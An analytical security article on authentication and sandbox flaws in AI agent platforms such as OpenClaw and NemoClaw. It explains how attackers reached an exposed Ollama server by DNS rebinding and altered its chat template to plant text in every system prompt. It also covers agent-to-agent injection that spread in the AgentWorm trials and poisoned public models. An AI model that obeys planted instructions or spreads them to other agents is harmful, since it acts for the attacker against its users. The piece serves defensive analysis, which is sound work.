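NemoClaw would have greatly reduced the damage from the stolen-token attack on OpenClaw in January. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw's gateway inside a sandbox, so a thief who switched off OpenClaw's container would only have moved the commands elsewhere in that sandbox. OpenClaw's token gives no control over the limits OpenShell sets on the sandbox.

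The same applies to the flaw that let a model use OpenClaw's configuration tool to rewrite the platform's sandbox policy. Hostile text might still cause the model to damage OpenClaw's settings, but the rules that confine OpenClaw are kept outside those settings.

Keeping API keys outside the sandbox would have helped against flaws like the one in Claude Code, where a project redirected requests that carried the user's key. The attacker's server would have received only a placeholder, and the network rules should have blocked the request anyway. NVIDIA offers an exception for people who run Claude Code inside the sandbox with their own credentials. OpenShell also blocks access to the cloud metadata service, which LiteLLM's forwarding routes could reach.

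These protections don't prevent misuse of the services an agent is supposed to use. NVIDIA warns that every allowed address is a possible route for stealing data. Its ready-made rules for Outlook and GitHub let the agent access email and change code, so an impostor whom OpenClaw accepted as the owner could still do both through the agent.

Users can also turn off much of the network protection. The "Personal" setting lets any program in the sandbox connect to almost any address on the two standard web ports, with no inspection of what it sends. NVIDIA recommends this setting only for trusted personal work.

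### A model server that anyone nearby could use (CVE-2026-65105)

NemoClaw can use a cloud provider's model or run one on the user's computer. Ollama, an open-source program that runs language models and answers requests from other software, is one option for local models. NVIDIA recommends it for sensitive work because the data stays on the machine.

In *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*, Itach and Luz (2026) found that NemoClaw had exposed this model server to outsiders. Luz had published the ClawJacked attack on OpenClaw six months earlier.

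The exposure came from a fix for an ordinary networking problem. Ollama normally listens only on the loopback address, which programs inside a container can't use to reach the host, so NemoClaw started Ollama with a setting that made it listen on every network interface. The installer still showed users a message that Ollama was on "localhost", so they could easily have thought it was private.

Ollama has no login, so any device on the same network could send it requests. For requests from web pages, it relies on two checks:

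- **Origin:** Ollama compares the Origin header with a list of approved sites, but it also accepts any request whose Origin and Host headers match.
- **Host:** Ollama refuses requests whose Host header isn't a recognized local name.

Ollama's Host header check stops DNS rebinding, but Ollama skips it when listening beyond the loopback address. NemoClaw's setting therefore disabled that protection. The Origin check didn't help because the Origin and Host headers match after a rebinding.

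The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) traces the Host check to an earlier rebinding flaw that Ollama's developers fixed in March 2024. The exemption may have seemed sensible because other computers can reach a shared server under names Ollama can't predict. An administrator who deliberately shares a server might be expected to add other protection, but NemoClaw's users hadn't chosen to share one.

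An attacker who reached Ollama could run prompts on the victim's hardware, read the instructions stored with its models, delete models or fill the disk with new ones. They could also publish models under the victim's Ollama account. Most seriously, they could change the model the agent used.

By August, up-to-date versions of Chrome and Firefox would probably have interrupted the web-page version of the attack with a permission prompt. According to The Hacker News, Luz tested the complete attack in Firefox on a Mac. Another device on the same network could contact Ollama directly, without triggering a browser prompt.

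### A hidden addition to every conversation

An agent sends its model a structured list of messages, usually including a system prompt that contains the application's standing instructions. The model reads a single stretch of text, so the model server uses a chat template to combine the messages and mark who wrote each one.

Itach and Luz first considered changing the system prompt stored with the model. This would have worked if someone used Ollama directly, but OpenClaw sends its own system prompt, which replaces the stored one. They instead changed the template to add their text to every system prompt, including OpenClaw's. The rest of the template stayed the same, as did the model's name and size.

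In the demonstration, the agent first answered a question normally. After the researchers opened the hostile page and asked again, the answer included a marker they had planted. The change also affected later conversations and any other program that used the model.

The demonstration showed that the model would follow a planted instruction. Itach and Luz list stealing files and inserting weaknesses into code as possible uses of the attack, but the demonstration didn't show either. Both would depend on whether the model obeyed a more harmful instruction and on what the agent was allowed to do. The planted text would be in every prompt, though, so the attacker wouldn't need the agent to read a particular email or web page.

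An operator can see the change to the chat template, because Ollama shows a model's template on request. An attacker would use the same feature to copy the original before altering it. In Expert Insights' *NVIDIA NemoClaw AI Agent Flaw*, Luz describes the change as "one layer beneath anything a guardrail or an operator can see", which is too strong for the operator. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) recommends keeping a known-good copy of the template for comparison. But most people have probably never looked at a chat template, and nothing in OpenClaw would have prompted them to.

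Attackers have already used chat templates without needing an exposed server, because users downloaded the altered model themselves. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. He found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. The main campaign hid Windows malware in the model files and later changed the template to make the model print the command that unpacked it. The number of victims in the title is based on downloads and is probably too high, since some people may never have run the model or the command.

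### How a confined agent was still compromised

OpenShell's limits on files, processes and network connections all kept working during the attack on Ollama. The model server was outside the sandbox, and the agent needed access to it. The altered model's answers arrived by an approved route, and the agent acted on them as it would on any others.

Running OpenClaw in the sandbox was still much safer than running it directly on the host. An agent following the attacker's instructions couldn't read the user's login keys unless they were in the sandbox, and it couldn't send data to an unlisted address without the operator's approval.

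Even in a sandbox, an agent with permission to change a company's code could add a vulnerability to it, and one that can post to Slack could mislead the user's colleagues. Itach and Luz conclude that the harm depends more on the resources an agent is authorized to use than on the sandbox boundary. That seems right for a work agent with many connections, but the sandbox would contain most of the damage from an agent that only edits files in one folder.

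The effect resembles a prompt injection, but a missing login caused it. The web page couldn't have changed the template if Ollama had required a token or NemoClaw had left the Host check working. A stronger sandbox around the agent wouldn't have prevented the change.

### Which versions are safe

NVIDIA and the researchers differ on which version fixed the flaw. According to eSecurity Planet, NVIDIA's August 25 bulletin lists NemoClaw for Linux up to version 0.0.25 as affected but also lists 0.0.25 as containing the fix, so you can't tell from the version number alone whether a copy is safe. Luz told The Hacker News that version 0.0.35 fixed the flaw on macOS and Linux.

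NVIDIA's setup guides suggest how both could be partly right. An early edition of NVIDIA's *Use a Local Inference Server* told Linux users who already ran Ollama to make it listen on every interface. By version 0.0.31, NVIDIA described a safer setup, with Ollama on the loopback address behind a proxy. Another edition adds that NemoClaw resets Ollama to loopback when it manages Ollama as a system service. NVIDIA may have introduced the new design around 0.0.25 and extended it in later releases to installations that were still exposed. For macOS and Linux users, 0.0.35 is the sensible minimum version.

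The new design blocks both routes. The proxy requires a token, so other devices on the network can't use the model without one. Returning Ollama to the loopback address also turns its Host check back on, which stops the rebinding attack.

The problem took longer to fix on Windows. In August, NemoClaw still exposed Ollama when Ollama ran directly on Windows and the agent ran in a Docker container. According to Luz, version 0.0.34 had added a warning for this setup but no fix. The NVIDIA release notes for 0.0.39 still describe restarting Ollama on Windows with "the reachable binding".

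Under NVIDIA's current security guide, Ollama on Windows must listen only on loopback before NemoClaw will use it. The newest release in NVIDIA's notes is 0.0.138. Anyone who set up NemoClaw on Windows earlier should upgrade and check that Ollama listens only on loopback, particularly since Ollama's own NemoClaw instructions also recommended opening it beyond loopback in some cases.

As of August 25, nobody had reported an attack using this flaw, but attackers do look for model servers. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) describes malware that had infected more than 3,400 servers by October, most of them running AI tools such as LiteLLM and Ollama.

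NVIDIA rated CVE-2026-65105 at 8.1 out of 10, but the rating doesn't match the published attack very well. stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) shows that NVIDIA based the score on an attacker who is on a neighboring network, such as the same Wi-Fi, and needs no help from the user. The published attack can come from anywhere, but it requires the user to visit a web page.

The rating also lists no integrity impact, meaning an attacker can't alter anything. That is hard to defend, because Itach and Luz altered the model's template. Rating the integrity impact as high would raise the score to 8.8.

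### Sandboxes with unlocked entrances

People and programs outside a sandbox often need to see or control what is inside it. Each connection that allows this needs its own access check, and OpenClaw left that check out at least twice.

OpenClaw can give its agent a web browser inside a sandbox. A small server called the browser bridge passes commands to the browser. In CVE-2026-28468, the bridge accepted commands without requiring the gateway's token or password. NVD (2026) reports that an attacker on the same machine could list the open tabs, run scripts in them and copy cookies and session data. If the agent had logged in to a website, the attacker could have taken over its session there.

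The flaw affected versions from 2026.1.29-beta.1 until the fix in 2026.2.14. VulnCheck first rated it as requiring ordinary user privileges on the machine, then changed this to none the next day. Under both ratings the attacker had to be local, so the flaw is less serious than one that anyone could exploit over the internet.

The second missing check was in a remote-view route based on noVNC, software for viewing and controlling another screen from a web browser. An owner might use it to see what the agent is doing or to help it through a login page. GitLab's *GHSA-92jp-89mq-4374* (2026) explains that this route exposed the credentials for an interactive browser session, apparently to anyone who could reach the route, without requiring them to log in.

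This flaw has a lower severity score, 6.5, although the rating assumes an attack over the network. It first appeared in version 2026.2.21 and lasted until 2026.4.10. Judging by OpenClaw's date-based version numbers, it appeared a week after the browser-bridge fix. The developers had evidently fixed the bridge without requiring authentication on every route into the sandbox.

In both cases the sandbox was there to protect the host from whatever the browser loaded. Even if it had confined the browser perfectly, it would not have stopped an outside attacker from taking the browser's logins.

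Besides the Ollama flaw, NemoClaw had one of its own. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65098* (2026), an entry from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, describes weak authentication in the tool that helps users connect to NemoClaw remotely, which might have let an attacker run code or alter data. NVIDIA published this flaw on the same day as the Ollama one, and it also scores 8.1, though the attack is harder to carry out.

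### What sandbox makers leave to their customers

Many developers rent sandboxes from a cloud company and build their own agent products on them. The company handles isolation, and the developer usually has to decide who may use each sandbox.

Cloudflare's *Security model* states this division clearly. Cloudflare runs each sandbox in its own virtual machine and takes responsibility for keeping sandboxes apart, limiting their resource use and preventing container escapes. Under "What you must implement", the document lists authentication and authorization first, followed by input validation, rate limiting and application security.

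This is a reasonable division, because Cloudflare can't know which of a customer's users should be able to access which files. But a developer could easily take "complete isolation" to mean more than it does. If an application puts two users in the same sandbox, they can read each other's files. If it accepts a sandbox ID from anyone who sends one, a stranger might get into a user's sandbox. Cloudflare warns that these IDs aren't cryptographically secure and shouldn't replace a login.

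The web addresses for programs inside a sandbox need similar care. Cloudflare's preview addresses contain a random token, and anyone who has the address can use the service behind it. A random host name is the only protection for its quick tunnels. This is fine for showing a colleague a test page, but a link pasted into a public bug report would give every reader the same access. Cloudflare recommends adding a login for anything sensitive.

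NemoClaw includes gateway authentication as one of its five layers, so NVIDIA takes on more of this work. That layer covers OpenShell's gateway and any dashboard, but it didn't cover Ollama, which NemoClaw had also installed or started for the user. Buyers comparing such products have reason to ask which connections the authentication covers, including those to supporting programs outside the sandbox.

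### Evidence that people need the sandbox too

Better authentication wouldn't solve every problem with agents. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines hostile instructions that spread from one OpenClaw agent to another through shared channels. The attacker has no stolen token and is another participant in a conversation that the owner has allowed the agent to join.

The researchers tested OpenClaw's built-in defenses with four language models, running 180 trials for each setup. They counted a trial as a full success for the attacker if the instructions became permanent, ran after a restart and spread to others.

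| Defense | Instructions became permanent | Instructions spread | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% | 65% |
| Limits on which commands the agent could run | 75% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Limiting commands stopped the harmful action but barely affected the spread. The sandbox stopped both, because changes to the agent's files stayed in a temporary container that OpenClaw later discarded. Written warnings to the model were much less reliable. Even with the strictest warnings tested, the attacker still succeeded in 37% of trials.

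Zhang and colleagues didn't test gateway authentication in the same way, but they argue that it can't help because the instructions arrive in a session the gateway has already accepted. Their argument is convincing for this attack, though it rests on reasoning about how OpenClaw works rather than on an experiment.

They then looked at how people configure OpenClaw by collecting every configuration file they could find through GitHub's public index on April 27, 2026. They found 104 files from 88 repositories, including 49 templates, 36 backups of users' settings and 14 files from active deployments. They removed duplicates and files they couldn't read automatically, then checked the remaining 82 for command limits, a sandbox and gateway authentication.

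None of the 82 files had a sandbox, 3 had command limits, and 51 had gateway authentication. Of the 36 backups, 29 had authentication, compared with only 2 of the 14 active deployments. None of the backups or active deployments had command limits.

The researchers conclude that operators "protect the wrong boundary". That goes too far, given how many of OpenClaw's flaws let outsiders through the gateway. The 29 users also probably did not choose authentication over a sandbox. By default, OpenClaw's setup generates a token and leaves the sandbox off, so many of them may have just accepted the defaults.

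The count of zero sandboxes may also be too low. The survey looked for `tools.sandbox`, but OpenClaw's main sandbox setting appears to be under `agents.defaults.sandbox`. A configuration file might not show that someone runs all of OpenClaw inside a virtual machine or a package such as NemoClaw. People who publish their settings on GitHub may not be typical users. The survey is evidence that running without a sandbox is common, but weaker evidence that nobody uses one.

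Inconvenience probably explains some of this. The researchers found 14 GitHub issues about problems with OpenClaw's command approvals. In one, an operator reported losing 20 to 30 minutes a day to approvals and had switched to a weaker setting.

Zhang and colleagues recommend turning the sandbox on by default. NemoClaw already does this, but only for people who choose to install it.

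## What the cases share and where they differ

The last column of the table compares the eight cases by whether the product's sandbox, if it had no bugs and sat where it normally does, would have prevented the harm, reduced it or changed nothing.

| Case | Attacker's starting point | Missing check | Power gained | Fix | With a flawless sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's leaked token | A web page the user opened | Did the user choose this gateway address? | Administrator rights | Ask first, and later tie each token to its gateway | No change: the attacker could switch it off |
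| ClawJacked | A web page, plus a guessable password | Which site is connecting, and how often has it failed? | Administrator rights | Apply the usual checks to every browser connection | No change: the attacker could switch it off |
| OpenClaw's identity errors | A chat account or a limited login | Is the caller who they claim to be, with the rights they claim? | From giving the agent orders to full administration | Match permanent IDs and limit what callers can grant | Reduced for chat impostors, no change for new administrators |
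| MCP tools | A web page, or a hostile tool server | Who is calling, and is this sign-in address safe? | Tool calls or commands on the user's machine | Logins, header checks and safer handling of addresses | No change: the tools ran outside it |
| Claude Code | A project the user opened | Has the user agreed to trust the project? | Commands as the user, or the API key | Wait for the answer | No change: it hadn't taken effect |
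| LiteLLM | The internet, sometimes with an example key | Is this token valid? | Tools, provider keys or code in the container | Refuse unknown tokens and replace example keys | Reduced: it protected the host but not the keys |
| ServiceNow | The internet, plus a shared secret and an email address | Does the sender own this address? | Any user's rights | New secrets, and no example agent | No change: the agent made permitted changes |
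| NemoClaw | A web page or a nearby device | Who is using the model server? | Lasting instructions in the model | A token, and a loopback-only server | Reduced: it limited what the agent could reach |

A flawless sandbox wouldn't have fully prevented the harm in any of these cases, and in five of them it would have changed nothing.

Running the whole platform in a sandbox would have helped more than strengthening the existing sandbox. NemoClaw does this with OpenClaw, and the same approach would have limited the attacks on MCP tools and Claude Code, though it would have made no difference at ServiceNow.

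OpenClaw has also had serious sandbox escapes, which a perfect sandbox would prevent. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) describes two in OpenShell, the sandbox that NemoClaw also uses. OpenShell checked a file's location before using it, and an attacker could swap in a location outside the sandbox between the two steps. The escape that allowed writing scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity. Cyera also found that OpenClaw let a client claim to be acting for the owner without checking the claim against the client's login. Code running in the sandbox could make this claim falsely and take over the gateway's configuration, so fixing only the sandbox would have left attackers another route.

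In most of the eight cases, the software accepted something easy to obtain as proof of permission. OpenClaw accepted a loopback address or a display name, and ServiceNow accepted an email address. LiteLLM accepted tokens it didn't recognize, and Claude Code let a project approve its own tool servers.

The cases differ in how much the model's behavior mattered. Most of the attacks didn't require tricking a model. ServiceNow's agent, for example, did what it should by obeying someone the platform had identified as an administrator. Better resistance to prompt injection might have helped against the NemoClaw attack, but the planted text arrived in the system prompt, which models generally have good reason to follow.

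### How typical are these flaws?

Eight well-publicized cases can't show how common such flaws are. The best data comes from Suwansathit and colleagues, who sorted OpenClaw's security advisories by component at two points in 2026.

| Part of OpenClaw | February | April 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 (21%) | 121 (26%) |
| Chat channels | 35 (18%) | 119 (25%) |
| Rules on which commands may run | 46 (24%) | 77 (16%) |
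| Handling of tool calls | 40 (21%) | 69 (15%) |
| Container boundary | 17 (9%) | 39 (8%) |
| Everything else | 12 (6%) | 45 (10%) |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

The gateway and chat channels' combined share of the advisories rose from 39% to 51%. In February, flaws in the rules on commands had been the largest group. Many of those flaws came from judging a command by its text, which may not show what the command does when it runs.

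Container flaws were less common than gateway flaws but about as severe. Of the 39 container advisories, 2 were critical and 14 were high, a combined 41%, compared with 45% for the gateway.

The 51% is only a rough guide to how many flaws were pre-sandbox flaws. Some gateway advisories have nothing to do with logins. In one that GitLab lists, the gateway didn't check the names of its chat transcript files, so an attacker who already had the gateway's token or password could make it read or write files elsewhere on the machine. Conversely, Suwansathit and colleagues count a remote view of the sandbox as a sandbox problem, although the flaw was that it didn't require a login.

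### What the counts leave out

The number of advisories also depends on how hard people look. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit. AISLE, which uses AI to search for flaws, promoted itself as the top source of OpenClaw disclosures after reporting 15. *Eight Critical Bugs, One Day* (oolong-tea-2026) says that a single researcher filed eight reports on March 19 about bugs that were already there the day before. Each report concerned a different trust boundary and was rated 9.0 or higher.

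OpenClaw's developers then decide which reports to accept. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger writes that the project had received 1,309 reports by April 30. The developers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected a larger share of the reports marked critical, 95 out of 109. Steinberger partly blames researchers' incentives, calling every CVE against OpenClaw "a career trophy".

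Many of these reports were probably worthless, but the developers also don't count prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it bypasses another protection. This may help explain why only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the text that the model reads, so the low number isn't evidence that prompt injection is rare.

Steinberger gives "if I already have the token I can do bad things" as an example of a bad report. He is right that this isn't a bug in the login, but the January leak was so serious because the token gave its holder so much power. A developer who dismisses every report of this kind could miss a design problem.

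There is less data on other products. 360's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* confirms 23 flaws across OpenClaw and ten products derived from it, and discusses how such products can inherit security problems. This suggests the problem extends beyond OpenClaw, but because the other products derive from it, the MCP and LiteLLM cases are better evidence that unrelated developers make similar mistakes.

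### What a professional audit found in September

The security company Trail of Bits had also audited OpenClaw by September 2026. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's announcement, reports 24 confirmed flaws. None were critical, 2 were high severity, 16 were medium and 6 were low. The developers fixed all those that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33.

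The auditors used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to help search for flaws, and then reviewed the results themselves. They found several recurring causes:

- **Lost permissions:** When an agent's request passed through several steps, the limits on it didn't always carry over.
- **Multiple names:** OpenClaw had more than one internal name for the same thing, and handled them inconsistently.
- **Mismatched checks:** OpenClaw checked one resource or action, then used or performed another.
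- **Outdated access:** A long-running agent could continue a task after someone had revoked its access.

In many of the earlier flaws, OpenClaw had no check or had deliberately made an exception. The causes found in the audit suggest that OpenClaw now has more of the right checks but doesn't always apply them throughout a request.

Steinberger described an example of lost permissions in a Hacker News discussion, kykeonaut's *OpenClaw privilege escalation vulnerability*. An earlier fix had made the gateway pass along the caller's permissions when someone approved a new device. But a chat command for approving devices used the same function without passing them along, and the function allowed the request when the permissions were missing. A client with limited access could therefore approve a device as an administrator. If the function had refused such requests by default, the omission would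 have been an ordinary bug instead of a security flaw.

The absence of critical flaws is encouraging but hard to compare with the earlier advisories, because different people found and rated the flaws. The audit was also not entirely independent. It was part of OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a program in which security engineers review findings before sending them to a project's maintainers, and OpenAI employs Steinberger and supports OpenClaw. Still, Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the program found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in its first week.

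### How many gateways are on the internet?

Internet scans find only the gateways that other machines can reach, and their totals vary widely. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* counted 40,214 OpenClaw instances in early February 2026. Constantinescu's (2026) *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* reported more than 135,000 on February 12. In May, Cyera reported about 65,000 from the search engine Shodan and about 180,000 from another, ZoomEye.

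Adding Cyera's figures gives a misleading total of 245,000, because both search engines scan the same internet and probably found many of the same servers. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* more sensibly gives a range of 65,000 to 180,000. Because the two results for the same month differ by a factor of almost three, it is unclear whether the number of exposed servers rose or fell after February.

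A single scan can also count the same machine more than once. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard found 40,214 instances at 28,663 unique IP addresses. SecurityScorecard also breaks down 4,574 unique addresses by hosting company, but the companies' totals add up to more than 7,100.

SecurityScorecard says the number of exposed instances grew from 24,034 to 40,214 while it wrote its report. However, it got the first number by searching for page titles and the second by searching for OpenClaw's icon, so at least some of the increase probably came from the change of method. In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, the company's Jeremy Turner says exposure usually falls after a first scan but in this case kept rising as more people adopted the software. That is plausible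 for a new product, though the size of the increase is uncertain.

An exposed gateway isn't necessarily easy to break into, since it may be up to date and have a strong token. But most of these gateways probably didn't have the fix for the leaked token. Of 23,505 dashboards, 78% were still titled Clawdbot or Moltbot, and the OpenClaw name arrived on January 29, the same day as the fix. SecurityScorecard's own estimate is lower. It flagged 35.4% of the deployments it observed as vulnerable to remote code execution.

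Sources also disagree about whether OpenClaw's default settings caused the exposure. SecurityScorecard says that OpenClaw listens on every network interface "out of the box", while Luz and GitLab both say it listens only on the loopback address. OpenClaw's documentation from later in the year suggests that the default depends on the installation. On an ordinary computer it is loopback, but in a container it is every interface.

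SecurityScorecard found 45% of the exposed instances on Alibaba Cloud, so it may have generalized from cloud servers, where containers are common. Even in a container, the current gateway won't start if it is set to listen on every interface without authentication, and OpenClaw's container image doesn't open a port on the host by itself. Bifrost's defaults differed in the same way.

### Are these ordinary web flaws?

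SecurityScorecard argues that AI agents inherit old classes of vulnerability and make their effects worse, rather than creating new ones. Rapid7 similarly writes that AI requires "adaptation, not reinvention", and that companies can still rely on measures such as separating networks and limiting credentials.

The best evidence for this view is that none of the fixes in the eight cases needed a new security technique. The WebSocket standard had recommended checking a connection's origin since 2011, and code editors had the same Git problem in 2021 that Claude Code had later.

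Others think agents are different because they have standing authority, meaning permission to act in many places without asking each time. In June, Luz (2026) argued in *What the OpenClaw vulnerability reveals about the future of agentic AI security* that agents introduce a new security model. IBM writes that agents touch nearly every layer of a system, so a leaked token can quickly give an attacker an operator's full control. CertiK says running an agent like OpenClaw is closer to managing "a privileged employee" than to installing a tool and forgetting about it.

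The ServiceNow case provides the strongest evidence that agents can make login flaws more harmful, because the same flaws existed with and without agents. Without agents, an impostor could do little more than send messages, but agents let the impostor create an administrator account.

Other systems have standing authority too. A stolen login for a company's build server can also let an attacker run commands and steal credentials. Agents seem to differ mainly in who runs them. A company usually has someone to look after its build server, but many people who connect an agent to their mail and files have no such help.

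Suwansathit and colleagues describe a newer problem in how agents tell whose instructions they are reading. When one OpenClaw agent sent a message to another, OpenClaw stored it as if the user had written it, because model providers expect a conversation to alternate between a user and an assistant. Someone who manipulated one agent could therefore give orders to others in the user's name.

OpenClaw's fix records where each message came from and adds a short label that the model can read. Code can record the origin reliably, but the model still has to weigh the label correctly. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest labeling all the text a model receives and using its origin to decide which tool calls to allow. That would move the decision back into code, although it could be hard to tell which text led to a particular call.

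The first view is more convincing for the checks at the gateway. Developers already know how to verify a token or a website's origin, and calling the problem new could give them an excuse for not having done so. The second view is more useful for deciding how much access to give an agent, and when the model has to work out who is speaking.

### Defenses that follow from the cases

The server should decide what each caller may do. This would have stopped OpenClaw clients from choosing their own permissions or claiming to act for the owner. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, team gateways can now give each person a role that limits their permissions regardless of what their client requests. This requires setting up a verified login for each person in place of a shared token.

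Permanent identifiers would have stopped impostors from using other people's names to pass as them in OpenClaw's chats, though they would have made setup somewhat less convenient. OpenClaw still lets owners turn name matching back on for eight chat services.

Removing the special treatment of localhost would have made ClawJacked much harder. OpenClaw has done this for web pages, and it no longer treats a connection as local if there are signs a proxy forwarded it. Owners can also remove the exemptions that other local programs still have, but then a faulty program on the same machine could lock the owner out by repeatedly sending the wrong password.

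A separate credential for policy changes would have kept a thief with the leaked token from switching off OpenClaw's safeguards. The owner would need to enter it when changing those settings, which most people presumably do rarely. The dashboard shouldn't store this credential with the token, or an attacker could steal both in the same way. OpenClaw's shared token still gives access to these settings.

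Short-lived secrets offer limited protection against the attacks in these cases. depthfirst's exploit took milliseconds, so a token that expired after an hour would have been valid for long enough. Short-lived secrets would help more against someone who finds an old token in a log, or as a replacement for a secret that never changes, like ServiceNow's.

Expiry also works only if the server stops accepting the old secret. OSV's *CVE-2026-43585* (2026) describes how OpenClaw read certain tokens at startup and kept accepting them after the owner replaced them. The developers fixed this in version 2026.4.15. OpenClaw's instructions now tell owners to confirm that the old secret no longer works. Short-lived secrets can also disrupt long tasks, since an overnight job may fail if its token expires and it can't get another.

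These five measures don't cover every case. OpenClaw's dashboard, Claude Code and LiteLLM all sent secrets to addresses that an attacker could choose, so software should also send each secret only to the address it is meant for. Claude Code also needed to wait for the user's consent before acting on a project's settings. OpenClaw's gateway now guards against default keys by refusing to start with an example token or password copied from published instructions. LiteLLM could adopt the same rule with little effort.

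### Have these defenses been tested?

No published test appears to cover all five measures together. The AgentWorm study tested sandboxes and limits on commands, but not gateway authentication. Individual patches show that a measure can block a known attack, which is weaker evidence than a test in which attackers can try other attacks.

Steinberger writes that the number of reports has fallen significantly as the developers made OpenClaw more secure. Suwansathit and colleagues' dates show a similar decline, from about 12.5 advisories a day in the last twelve days of February to about 5.4 a day from March 1 to April 15. Better defenses may explain some of this, but researchers may also have found the easiest bugs first or moved on to other products.

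A more useful test would repeat the published attacks against a gateway with all five measures turned on, then have a security team try to bypass the measures. It would also need to count how many ordinary tasks stopped working, since users tend to turn off protections that get in their way.

Steinberger says the security work has already taken some features away from ordinary users. The developers tightened their lists of approved senders and accepted that some things would stop working on single-machine setups that had been fine before. He thinks most of the work addresses threats from sharing an agent with other people, which most users never face. That may be true of the scope and pairing flaws, but the leaked token and ClawJacked both affected people who used OpenClaw alone on their own computer. For those users, the added protection seems worth an occasional extra approval or a longer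 setup.
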